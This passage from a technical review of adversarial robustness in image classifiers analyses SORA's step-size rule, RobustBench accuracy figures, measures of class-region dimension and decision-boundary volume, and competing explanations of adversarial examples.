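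For a two-class linear classifier, Hv is always parallel to g, so PertAlign is exactly 1. Rescaling the logits for this classifier changes the top eigenvalue but not PertAlign. However, PertAlign doesn't detect curvature that only shortens the gradient.

A high PertAlign is better evidence that the gradient is stable than that the perturbation is strong. Teymourian and colleagues point out that the misalignment is zero when v is parallel to H⁻¹g, and they interpret this as the perturbation following the best second-order step. That interpretation is doubtful, because H⁻¹g gives more weight to the least curved directions and makes a poor attack.

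In a CIFAR-10 run with one-step training, PertAlign began to drop at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracies under one-step and multi-step attacks visibly separated. GradAlign gave the same amount of warning but needs an additional gradient. After the accuracies separated, PertAlign was close to zero, so a second attack step would have been almost perpendicular to the first.

### SORA's step-size rule

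SORA uses the two gradients to choose a step that doesn't overshoot the peak of the loss. Let p = sign(g), and let g′ be the gradient after a step of αp. Under the quadratic model, a step of size a raises the loss by

a‖g‖₁ + ½a²pᵀHp

If pᵀHp is negative, the maximum is at a = −‖g‖₁/pᵀHp. The two gradients also give pᵀg′ = ‖g‖₁ + αpᵀHp. Solving this for pᵀHp and substituting gives the best step size,

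α* = α / (1 − R), where R = pᵀg′ / ‖g‖₁

In the grey-level example, the slope is 0.8 at the start and 0.4 after a step of 2. R is 0.5, so the rule gives 2/0.5 = 4, which is where the loss peaks. If R is 1 or more, the loss isn't bending downward, so SORA takes the largest step it allows.

The training algorithm changes the formula in several ways:

- It replaces the numerator α with a constant, 0.02, and limits the result to 2ε.
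- It keeps a moving average of R, in which each batch has a weight of 5%, and uses the resulting step size on the next batch.
- It draws a separate step for each input value, uniformly between 0 and α*, so the average step at the upper limit is ε.

The rule is approximate because its numerator is constant. In the same example, R is 0.5 after a step of 2 and −1 after a step of 8. The exact formula gives 4 in both cases, but a constant numerator of 0.02 (5.1 grey levels) gives 10.2 and 2.6.

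At ε = 8/255, SORA shortens the step only when the average R falls below about 0.68. On CIFAR-10 this happened only in a few early batches. For the rest of training the step stayed at its upper limit, so the second-order information had no effect and SORA acted as a one-step attack with random step sizes. On PathMNIST, a set of 28 × 28 images of colorectal tissue in nine classes, the step size changed throughout training.

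### How well SORA works

The table compares SORA with other methods on PreActResNet-18 networks at ε = 8/255. N-FGSM (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) starts from larger random noise and doesn't clip the total perturbation to ε. AAER (Lin, Yu and Liu, 2024) adds a penalty on training examples whose loss went down. "AA" means accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, AA | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AA | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, AA |
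|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sign step | 0.0% | 36.5% | 0.4% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| GradAlign | 42.5% | 45.7% | 0.8% | – | – |
| ELLE | 40.6% | 79.8% | 34.6% | – | – |
| N-FGSM | 44.0% | 74.9% | 1.9% | 49.4% | 15.5% |
| AAER | 44.0% | 81.4% | 1.9% | 48.3% | 17.2% |
| SORA | 43.8% | 84.9% | 35.5% | 57.3% | 18.6% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 42.3% | 83.5% | 40.8% | – | – |
| PGD, 10 steps | 46.2% | 77.6% | 50.7% | – | – |

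SORA's clearest advantage was on PathMNIST, where N-FGSM and AAER lost nearly all their robustness. ELLE came within a point of SORA but took considerably more time or memory. On ImageNet-100, SORA had much better clean accuracy and slightly better robust accuracy, but these figures come from a single run.

Multi-step training remained more robust than SORA on PathMNIST. Two-step PGD needs three forward and three backward passes per batch, one more of each than SORA. It gained 5.3 points under AutoAttack but lost 1.4 points in clean accuracy. Ten-step PGD gained 15.2 points and lost 7.3.

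The PathMNIST comparison also favours SORA because Teymourian and colleagues used that dataset to choose the constant 0.02 and the 5% weight. With a constant of 0.05 and the same upper limit, accuracy under ten-step PGD was 20% to 24%, compared with 36% to 46% with 0.02. They report that they searched over the other methods' settings and found either none that worked well on PathMNIST or ones that did badly on other datasets.

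The paper's tables contain exceptions to its claim that SORA is the only fast method that matches or beats the best results in every setting. On PathMNIST with an SENet-18, accuracy under AutoAttack was 39.9% with ELLE and 34.8% with SORA. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, a Wide ResNet scored 16.6% with N-FGSM and 14.3% with SORA.

An ablation on PathMNIST tested the parts of the method separately:

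| Version | Clean | One sign step | PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SORA | 84.7% | 57.5% | 45.6% |
| Without random sampling of steps | 85.7% | 58.9% | 45.4% |
| With the step size clamped | 86.8% | 52.0% | 34.1% |
| Without the step-size rule | 89.9% | 28.3% | 17.2% |

Removing the step-size rule lowered accuracy under PGD by 28 points, so the rule clearly matters. Drawing a random step for each input value made almost no difference. This result only weakly supports the paper's argument that varied step sizes are crucial, although the random starting point still provides some variety.

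Architecture also affects how much the loss curves. In small vision transformers trained on CIFAR images, PertAlign stayed close to 1, and even plain one-step training didn't fail. In ResNets, PertAlign could fall to around 0.7 without a collapse. One-step training did fail on PathMNIST, however, where it left a small transformer with 82.4% accuracy under the one-step attack but 8.0% under AutoAttack.

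These experiments suggest that low curvature helps adversarial training by making strong examples easier to find. When the loss is nearly linear, an attack that uses little compute can find them, and training on them makes the network more robust. But low curvature doesn't replace strong examples. GradAlign and ELLE explicitly penalise curvature, and both left CIFAR-10 networks less robust than ten-step PGD training did.

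### Robust accuracy in late 2026

The highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is far above what adversarial training achieved in 2018. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed 186 networks listed on RobustBench as of July 2026. The leading CIFAR-10 entry at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, a WideResNet-94-16 that uses the MeanSparse method, classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack. In March 2021 the leading entry had a robust accuracy of 66.6%. The PreActResNet-18 networks that Teymourian and colleagues trained on ten-step PGD examples reached only 46.2%, so the record depends on a much larger network and other factors beyond the standard training method.

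Typical results are well below the record. The table gives the averages for each RobustBench ranking. The last column compares clean accuracy with that of a normally trained network of the same or a similar architecture.

| Benchmark | Networks | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Difference in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 points |
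| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points |

As the first section noted, the best ImageNet network that Scionis and colleagues tested reached about 54% at the same limit.

RobustBench treats AutoAttack and attacks designed for a particular defence as complementary, and a specially designed attack could still lower the 75.28%.

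## The size and dimension of class regions

A minimum-norm attack finds one point on the decision boundary. Gradient searches can also count the separate directions that lead across the boundary, and they can sample the whole region that a network assigns to a class.

### How many directions fool a network

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted how many mutually orthogonal perturbations fool a network at a single image. If the search starts with the gradient direction, the linear approximation of the loss can't help find the others, because the loss has zero slope in every direction perpendicular to the gradient.

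Their method divides the gradient equally among k perpendicular directions instead. The slope along each is then ‖g‖₂/√k. If the loss has to rise by γ to cause a mistake and each perturbation has length ε, all k directions work as long as

k ≤ (ε‖g‖₂ / γ)²

Tramèr and colleagues prove that no other set of perpendicular directions can be larger than this one, whose size cannot exceed D. For example, if g = (1, 1, 1, 1), the slope is 2 along the gradient and 1 along each pixel. An attacker who can move twice as far as the gradient direction requires can therefore succeed by changing any one of the four pixels instead of following the gradient.

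They tested this on MNIST with perturbations of ℓ2 length 5, which is a root-mean-square change of 0.18 per pixel. They also tried the perturbations on a second network, and drew random perturbations of the same length from the span of the directions.

| | Fully connected networks | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Directions that fool the first network | 44.28 | 15.18 |
| Of these, directions that also fool the second | 24.87 | 2.24 |
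| Random combinations that fool the first | 99% | 80% |
| Random combinations that fool the second | 89% | 63% |

Adversarial examples therefore fill a continuous region with many dimensions, but the number of dimensions, k, depends on ε. If the loss is nearly linear, γ/‖g‖₂ is the distance to the boundary, so k is the square of the ratio of ε to that distance. A k of 44 corresponds to a boundary 0.75 away, and doubling ε would quadruple k.

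Tramèr and colleagues used the Hessian to search for adversarial directions in a network with smooth activations, and found only one. They took the best perturbation under a quadratic model, then the best one perpendicular to it. The Hessian was small, so the first perturbation was almost parallel to the gradient, and the second didn't cause a misclassification. This is weak evidence about the number of adversarial directions, because the same procedure would find only one on a linear classifier too.

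Adversarial directions transfer to other networks because different networks have decision boundaries that lie close together. Along these directions on MNIST, the first network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image, and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first's. A perturbation of length 5 usually crosses both.

### Sampling a class region from noise

In March 2026, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, proposed that adversarial examples exist because each class region has far too many dimensions. They define a class's "perceptual manifold" as the set of all images to which the network assigns that class with over 90% probability, and sample it as follows:

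1. Draw every pixel value at random between 0 and 1.
2. Take a gradient step that raises the log-probability of the chosen class.
3. Clip the pixels to the valid range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probability exceeds 90%.

Their main measure of dimension is the participation ratio. It starts from the covariance matrix of the samples, whose eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_D are the variances along perpendicular directions:

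PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

Three equal variances give a ratio of 3. Variances of 9, 1 and 1 give 121/83, or about 1.5, because most of the spread is in one direction.

The table compares ordinary networks with photographs of the same classes. CLIP is a network that learned to match images with captions.

| Network | Input values | PR of the class region | PR of photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
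| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, 32 × 32 images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10–11 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, 224 × 224 images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

For ImageNet, the researchers lowered the threshold to 80%. For CLIP, they required a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 between CLIP's representations of the image and a text prompt. Photographs usually reach about 0.3 and noise about 0.25. A prompt of random letters gave about the same dimension as "a photo of a bedroom", and all the samples looked like noise.

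A second estimate of the dimension, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for photographs. The number of samples this method needs grows exponentially with the dimension, so 500 is only a lower bound.

Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks. Those with higher robust accuracy had lower participation ratios, down to about 250 for the most robust. ImageNet networks showed the same trend. Noise also had to be changed more to reach the class regions of robust networks. The average squared ℓ2 distance was about 600 for the regions with the lowest participation ratios and fell towards zero for those with the highest.

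On a network with 71% robust accuracy, gradient ascent turned some noise samples into recognisable images of horses, dogs and deer. These classes had participation ratios between 80 and 140. On a network with 43% robust accuracy, the ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016 and every sample still looked like noise.

The researchers argue that if a class region fills nearly all of the input space, every image must be close to it. They conclude that a network can't become robust until its class regions have about as few dimensions as human concepts.

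### The distance to an ellipsoid

To support this argument, they model the class region as a filled d-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre. Its effective radius R is the root mean square of its semi-axes. The expected squared distance from a random image is then about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

The first term comes from the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. In each of them, the mean squared difference between two independent random values between 0 and 1 is 1/6. The second term is the remaining distance within the ellipsoid's d dimensions, and it is zero if the ellipsoid is wide enough to reach the point.

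With D = 3,072, a 20-dimensional ellipsoid is at a squared distance of about 509. For a full-dimensional ellipsoid with semi-axes spread evenly between 6 and 30, the researchers report about 50. The formula gives 11 because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. Solving for the nearest point on the ellipsoid gives about 52, so the squared distance does fall far below 509 in this model.

The drop doesn't apply to actual networks, though, because their probabilities change continuously. Any image with over 90% probability for a class is surrounded by a small ball of images that also exceed 90%, so every such region has all 3,072 dimensions, whether or not the network is robust. With d = D, the first term is zero, and only the size of the region affects the distance.

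### What the participation ratio measures

The participation ratio describes how evenly the samples are spread over different directions, not how close the region is. Suppose a class region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, and gradient ascent moves each noise image straight to that boundary. The samples then have no variance perpendicular to the boundary and keep the noise's full variance in the other 3,071 directions, so the ratio is 3,071. Ignoring pixel limits, the ratio is the same whether the boundary is at a distance of 0.1 or 10 from a given photograph.

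The samples may also inherit their spread from the starting noise. Uniform noise the size of a CIFAR-10 image has a participation ratio of 3,072. Estimating it from a million samples, the number used for CIFAR-10, gives about 3,063, because random error makes the measured variances slightly unequal. For ImageNet-sized noise, the same number of samples gives about 130,800. The reported values of about 3,060 and over 130,000 are almost exactly what the noise would give before gradient ascent.

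The link between dimension and distance could arise in the same way. Suppose that gradient ascent adds to each noise image a random combination of the same ten directions, and that only the size of the change varies:

| Average squared distance moved | Participation ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,072 |
| 0.6 | 3,067 |
| 6 | 2,647 |
| 60 | 255 |
| 600 | 20 |

The ratio is lower when the noise must be moved further, even though the directions don't change. The trend over 18 networks may therefore mean only that confident class regions are further from noise in robust networks.

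The 90% threshold adds to that distance. In a two-class linear classifier, 90% probability requires a logit gap of log 9, or about 2.2. Halving the logits doubles the distance from the boundary to the confident region without changing any predicted class. Salvatore and colleagues note that robust networks usually assign only 60% to 70% probability to correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, while ordinary networks often exceed 95%, so the threshold is harder for robust networks to reach.

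The paper's appendices answer some of these concerns by repeating the distance measurements from photographs instead of noise. The distances were slightly shorter but closely tracked those from noise, so noise seems to be a reasonable substitute for photographs when measuring distance. The paper doesn't report participation ratios for these samples. A tiny perturbation is enough to change an ordinary network's classification, so samples that start as photographs should stay close to them and have a ratio near 10, even though samples that started as noise gave 3,060 in the same class region. Measuring this would test whether the ratio depends on the region or on the starting points.

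Another appendix compares the main directions of spread in the samples with those in photographs. Even for the most robust networks, the overlap was barely above chance, so a lower participation ratio doesn't mean that a class region has the same shape as the set of real images.

The CLIP result on small images is harder to attribute to the starting noise, because 2,650 is clearly below 3,063. The recognisable animals are also evidence of a real change, since following the gradient from noise produces images resembling the class in some robust networks but more noise in ordinary ones.

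### Random cuts through the input space

An earlier method gave a similar dimension but a different trend. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) started from a training image outside the target class and used gradient descent to search only within a random d-dimensional plane through that image. They looked for the smallest d at which the search reliably reached 50% probability for the target class.

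A line and a plane in three-dimensional space usually meet, because their dimensions add up to 3. By the same reasoning, if random planes of dimension d usually meet a class region in a D-dimensional input space, the region behaves as if it had at least D − d dimensions. In an ordinary ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, every class region had an effective dimension above 3,000.

In Fort and colleagues' experiments, better networks had higher-dimensional class regions. The dimension rose with the width of the network and the size of the training set, and it fell when the labels were random. It was also higher in networks that coped better with noise and common image corruptions. This doesn't directly contradict the 2026 trend, because they didn't measure accuracy under attack, but it does mean a high dimension isn't a sign of poor robustness in general. The link with performance isn't consistent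 either, since averaging the predictions of several networks improved performance but lowered the dimension.

The two studies also report different participation ratios for the photographs in a CIFAR-10 class. Fort and colleagues give 260, and the 2026 study gives about 10. But Fort and colleagues also report that 98 directions contain 90% of the variance, which would limit the ratio to about 121, so the figure of 260 seems to be a mistake or to use another definition.

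### The volume of the decision boundary

*Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) measures the boundary between regions instead of the regions. In D dimensions the boundary has D − 1 dimensions, and its "volume" is the equivalent of a curve's length or a surface's area.

Measuring the boundary's volume directly is impractical, so researchers estimate the volume of a thin band, or tube, around it. A formula that Hermann Weyl published in 1939 implies that a band extending a small distance ε on either side has about 2ε times the boundary's volume. For a circle of radius 1, the band is a ring with area 4πε, which is exactly 2ε times the circumference.

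To estimate the band's volume, Burfitt and colleagues draw 100,000 random points and apply a gradient sign step of size ε to each. The share of points whose label changes approximates the share of points within ε of the boundary. They use values of ε between 0.0003 and 0.003, and sample from small cubes around training images and around boundary points that lie between training images of different classes.

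They varied the dropout rate, the share of units switched off at random during training, and trained ten networks at each setting. For convolutional networks on MNIST, Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, the boundary volume around training images was lowest at or just below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. The volume between classes generally rose with dropout, even while accuracy was improving. Their summary that boundary volume is "inversely proportional" to accuracy is therefore too strong.

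Results for fully connected networks were less consistent. On Fashion MNIST, the best accuracy coincided with the largest boundary volume between classes. On CIFAR-10, three small peaks in accuracy coincided with three low points in that volume, but the measurements were noisy.

The method gives a lower bound on the band's volume because sign steps can miss a nearby boundary. Burfitt and colleagues found that the attack became much less effective after long training, because many points far from the training data had gradients that rounded to zero. They recommend another attack for those areas. This problem should be smaller inside the band, where the top two logits are nearly equal.

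Weyl's formula uses ℓ2 distances, but the sign step measures ℓ∞ distances. Burfitt and colleagues calculate that the ℓ2 distance to a randomly oriented flat boundary is on average about 0.80 times the ℓ∞ distance. This can't be right, because a vector's ℓ2 length is never smaller than its largest entry. The correct factor for 3,072 inputs is about 44. A constant factor wouldn't affect comparisons between networks on the same data, but this factor is smaller for boundaries that depend on only a few pixels.

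### Concentration of measure

Some researchers attribute adversarial examples to the input space itself. In high dimensions, most points lie close to any region that isn't extremely small, an effect called concentration of measure. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 in each of 3,072 coordinates, and a classifier is wrong on 1% of them. Two random inputs are typically about 78 apart, yet at least half of all inputs are within 2.33 of an error, and 99% are within 4.65. These limits hold for every classifier with that error rate, however it was trained.

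The argument limits how robust an imperfect classifier can be, but it doesn't explain why ordinary networks are so fragile. In the comparison of minimum-norm attacks, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a median distance to the boundary about eight times that of an ordinary one. Both have the same number of inputs, so the difference must come from what the networks learned. Salvatore and colleagues similarly object that the number of inputs is fixed, while their measure of dimension changes with training. Real images also aren't Gaussian noise, so the limits of 2.33 and 4.65 don't apply to them directly.

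### Predictive features that people don't use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial perturbations change patterns that do help predict the class. They defined a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if a small perturbation can remove or reverse that correlation.

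For example, suppose one feature averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Another averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.02. A linear classifier that uses only the larger feature makes 2.3% errors, and its boundary is a distance of 1 from a typical input. The most accurate linear classifier uses both features and makes fewer than one error in ten million, but it weights the smaller feature so heavily that its boundary is only 0.12 from a typical input.

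To test the idea on CIFAR-10, the researchers perturbed each training image until an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then relabelled it as that class. A slightly altered photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

| Training labels | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
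|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. If every dog is relabeled "cat", a network that learned the visible shape of a dog would misclassify real dogs as cats. The network classified 43.7% of test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, so the perturbations must have contained information about real cats.

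Ilyas and colleagues also built training images that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with some robustness. When they built the images from an ordinary network's features, the new network had almost no robustness.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions about new networks and about changes in training:

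| Explanation | Can a network learn real classes from relabelled adversarial images? | When do perturbations transfer? | What should make a network more robust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of measure | No reason to expect it | No specific prediction | Fewer errors |
| Non-robust features | Yes | When networks use the same features | Removing or ignoring those features |
| High-dimensional class regions | No specific prediction | No specific prediction | Lower-dimensional regions |

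The relabelling experiment and two results on transfer favour the feature explanation. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. Architectures that learned more from these images were easier to fool with the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

Tramèr and colleagues had already constructed a case in which adversarial perturbations don't transfer between classifiers. They modified images of 3s and 7s by adding a two-pixel pattern that a quadratic classifier could use but a linear one couldn't. Both classifiers were still easy to fool, but perturbations made for one no longer worked on the other. Without the pattern, over 60% of the perturbations had transferred.

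Salvatore and colleagues object that non-robust features can't explain why the participation ratio falls so far in robust networks. But a network that ignores small, highly predictive features should also have gentler slopes. A noise input then has to be changed more before the network classifies it confidently, which alone could lower the ratio.

The low dimension of real image data may still contribute to adversarial vulnerability by leaving a network's gradient unconstrained in directions where the data don't vary. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that if all the training data lie in a linear subspace, training can leave a two-layer network with a large gradient perpendicular to it. The fewer dimensions the data have, the larger this gradient is.

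Non-robust features don't account for every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that didn't transfer to other networks and from which a new network couldn't learn the real classes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and argues for treating them separately from perturbations that add or remove predictive features.
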